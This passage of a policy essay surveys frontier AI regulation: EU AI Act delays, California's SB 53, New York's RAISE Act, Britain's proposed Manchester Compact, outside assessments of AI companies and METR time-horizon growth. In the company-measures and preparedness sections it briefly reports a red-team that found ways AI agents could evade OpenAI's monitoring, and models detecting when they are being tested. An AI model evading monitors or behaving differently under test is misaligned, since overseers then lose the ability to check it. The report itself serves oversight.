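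The EU has weakened other parts of the Act by postponing them. Rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due in August 2026 and will now apply from 2 December 2027. The rules for AI built into products that other safety laws already cover will apply from 2 August 2028. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight of the 27 national governments had told the Commission which office would be the contact point for enforcement.

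These delays only partly fit the complaint that talk of catastrophe crowds out present harms. The EU kept its timetable for the most capable models while postponing rules on hiring and other everyday decisions. But it also added a ban on AI systems that make child abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026.

### California and New York

California's law grew out of an earlier bill, SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024. It would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes, hire auditors and be able to shut a model down. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of experts for advice. Their report supported more transparency, and in September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener. This fits the pattern Kingdon described, because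 people had argued over the details for more than a year before a version passed.

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, and follow what they publish. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers.

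The state can't order a test or block a release. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of the yearly revenue of any company large enough to be fined. A company deciding whether to delay a major product would probably worry more about its reputation than about the fine.

Outsiders can check a company's conduct against its published safety plan. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model without the safeguards its own published framework required, which OpenAI denied. Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own safety plan may now be breaking the law as well as a promise, although the attorney general has to decide to bring the case.

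New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The original text banned developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law. The changes removed the ban on releasing such models and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, which is stricter than California's usual deadline, and a new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers.

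Both laws could still lose force. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He can't repeal state laws himself, but Congress could override them, and one of the main federal bills would do so for three years.

### Britain's missing bill and the Manchester Compact

Britain hosted the first summit and has one of the best testing bodies, but it has no law on frontier AI. The Labour Party promised in its 2024 election manifesto to put binding rules on the few companies developing the most powerful models, but it has not yet introduced a bill since winning that election.

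Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for comprehensive AI legislation in September 2026. The government emphasised the role of existing regulators in its reply on 20 November and has given no timetable for a bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). Ten days later, Burnham told a committee of senior MPs that common international principles should come first.

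He hopes to get them from the G20, which Britain will lead in 2027. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, described him in September as presenting Britain as an honest broker. By 30 November he had a name for the deal, the Manchester Compact, and four aims:

- People can tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
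- Independent experts can check how developers manage those risks.
- AI serves purposes such as science and medicine and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

Burnham said that self-improving AI had "come a lot closer in recent months", as CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported. He will chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, and the AI Security Institute is due to publish proposed standards before the G20 meets in Miami. But he is aiming for agreement only at the November 2027 summit, and he acknowledged that governments might have to start introducing safeguards sooner.

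There is a case for an international agreement because Britain can't do much about a model that a company trains in California or Hangzhou, and a country that regulates alone may fear losing investment. In the model of two rival states, governments in the middle range stop racing only if each expects the other to stop. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that the plan needs both the United States and China.

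Agreement at the G20 will be difficult. The Greek news site Enikos, summarising a Politico report, lists American reservations, China's own ambitions, pressure from technology companies, internal disagreements and a very tight timetable as obstacles. The G20 works by consensus, and its members had just agreed to be cautious about new regulators. They might agree to report incidents to one another, since the United States and China have already agreed to set up a channel for that. They seem much less likely to accept a duty to let foreign experts inspect unreleased models.

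Some domestic measures needn't wait for international talks, though. For example, Parliament could give the AI Security Institute a legal right to test models before their release in Britain, but a company might respond by keeping its best models out of the country.

### Company measures

Companies have also given more outsiders access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in November with agreements covering METR and three other assessors, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

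The arrangement soon produced a useful finding but also showed its limits. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had been before October 2025, probably because AI was helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. Anthropic may be right, and publishing such details could make the race worse, but governments and the public have to take METR's word for its most important evidence.

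The strongest result from outside assessment came from a test at OpenAI. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes how two researchers spent three weeks looking for gaps in the system that watches the company's own AI agents. They found several ways an agent could avoid it, and that nobody was monitoring the training runs in which models learn by trial and error. In response, OpenAI now monitors those runs for its most capable models. The top step of the scale requires realistic tests like this one, but OpenAI could have refused to take part.

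Anthropic has also slowed down a little. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that it would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of development, by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. The AI Futures Project estimated in its reply, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. One likely reason is that Anthropic's smaller experiments continue during the delay. Other companies haven't stopped either. The delay may be worth more than the estimate suggests if Anthropic uses it to fix an important problem, but it gives lawmakers almost no extra time.

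### How far AI moves while a law is pending

The delay between passing a law and enforcing it matters more if the technology changes quickly. We can estimate how much more with METR's measure of AI progress, the time horizon.

METR's researchers, including Ziegler, Barnes and Chan (2025), timed skilled people on a large set of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to AI models. A model's 50% time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. For example, a model that completes most one-hour tasks, half of four-hour tasks and few ten-hour tasks has a four-hour horizon, though the model itself may need only a few minutes to do a four-hour task.

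In early 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about 50 minutes, which had been doubling roughly every seven months since 2019. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the longest horizon of any public model at 27 hours.

The growth during a delay is:

*growth = 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)*

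Most of the draft SAFE AI bill in Congress would take effect 18 months after it passed. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, it would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. A horizon of 27 hours would become 864 hours, about five months of full-time work. The table compares other delays at the current rate and at the older, slower one.

| Delay | Example | Growth if horizons double every 3.6 months | Growth if they double every 7 months |
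|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | SB 53, from signing to taking effect | 1.8 times | 1.3 times |
| 12 months | The Manchester Compact, from Burnham's speech to the planned agreement | 10 times | 3.3 times |
| 18 months | Most of the SAFE AI draft | 32 times | 5.9 times |
| 24 months | The AI Act, from becoming law to enforcement against model makers | 102 times | 11 times |

The doubling time seems fairly reliable. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. If the 3.6-month figure were wrong by 10% in either direction, the horizon would grow between 23-fold and 47-fold in 18 months.

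The horizons are much less certain. A systematic error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. At the current rate, that would shift the date at which models reach a given level by about four months, which is not enough for a slow law to take effect in time. The uncertainty is greatest for the best models, because few tasks are long enough to challenge them. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) cites Claude Opus 4.6, whose estimated horizon was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66. She had predicted 24 hours for the end of 2026, and the estimate for Opus 4.6 was already half that early in the year.

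A 32-fold longer time horizon doesn't make a model 32 times as capable, let alone 32 times as dangerous. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long were about equally hard for AI. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

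A bigger objection is that a computer can check the answers to these tasks, while much real work can't be checked that way. METR's November update included some tasks that require judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI for METR's own use, and METR's staff found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models are improving at this too. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that METR rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 borderline on that task, whereas a year earlier it had rated every model clearly below the bar.

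Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares extrapolations of METR's time-horizon measure with data on AI performance inside OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those in OpenAI's data and 41 times as long as those in Google's. Critics replied that some tasks employees give AI may be impossible for anyone, which would make the models look less capable than they are.

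Naam's 33-fold gap between models' extrapolated and real-world performance is almost exactly the growth that METR's trend implies over 18 months. If Naam is right and real-world performance grew at the same rate, then by the time a law that took 18 months to start came into force, models could do at real work roughly what the extrapolations imply they can do now. Regulators would still face a large change. Naam also thinks real-world progress is slower than the trend, which would give lawmakers more time.

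How much more time regulators have depends on the danger. Breaking into a computer has a clear result, so METR's measure is probably a better guide to hacking than to the subtler work of planning new research. Regulators may therefore have the least time to prepare for cyberattacks.

Rapid progress also affects some laws more than others. A duty to test every new frontier model covers models that don't exist yet. A fixed list of tests goes out of date, and so does a fixed threshold for the computation used in training if developers learn to build equally capable models with less. The European Commission can change its threshold without a new law, which is useful preparation, but increasing the number of trained evaluators takes longer.

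### Independent assessments of preparedness

The *International AI Safety Report* is the broadest assessment. Its experts review published research on what AI can do, what risks it creates and how well safeguards work, and governments comment on drafts. The 2026 edition found that 12 companies had published or updated frontier safety frameworks in 2025. It also warned that models were getting better at detecting when they were being tested, which makes good test results less reassuring. The report recommends no policies and gives no grades, so it offers only limited help in judging whether a particular country is ready. The field was also moving too fast for one report a year, so the team issued two shorter updates in late 2025.

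Other groups do grade companies. For the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), independent experts graded companies in six areas, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, the best of seven companies, Anthropic, got a C+, and no company scored higher than D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe. The best overall grade in the December edition was still a C+. SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored companies' risk management in the same year and rated none better than "weak", with Anthropic scoring highest at 35%.

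The Future of Life Institute's campaign for a ban on superintelligence is a weak reason to dismiss the first index, because the panel gave the grades and SaferAI reached a similar conclusion with a different method. A more serious problem is that both assessments rely heavily on documents. A company that publishes a lot can score better than one that does good work in private, just as countries could score well on the Global Health Security Index for plans that failed them in a pandemic. The grades are therefore better evidence of what companies have written down than of how they would perform in an emergency. A low grade for existential safety is less likely to reflect unpublished work, since a company with a convincing plan would have good reason to publish it.

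Exercises come closer to testing performance. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ran what it called the federal government's first tabletop exercise on AI security incidents. More than 50 specialists from agencies and companies spent four hours working through an imagined attack on an AI system and practised sharing information. The agency ran a second exercise that September and used the lessons in a playbook published in January 2025. It then lost about a third of its staff in that year's federal job cuts, so some of the people who had practised the response had left. The exercises also covered only attacks on AI systems and did not rehearse a model escaping its developer's control.

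In autumn 2026, a cyberattack hit Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which pays state pensions and benefits. Burnham said the speed and nature of the attack suggested the use of AI tools, though investigators had not finished their work. He ordered a review of every department's cyber defences, and the government promised to pass a bill that would make essential services report serious attacks within 24 hours. The bill did not cover government services such as the DWP, and ministers promised only to review whether it should.
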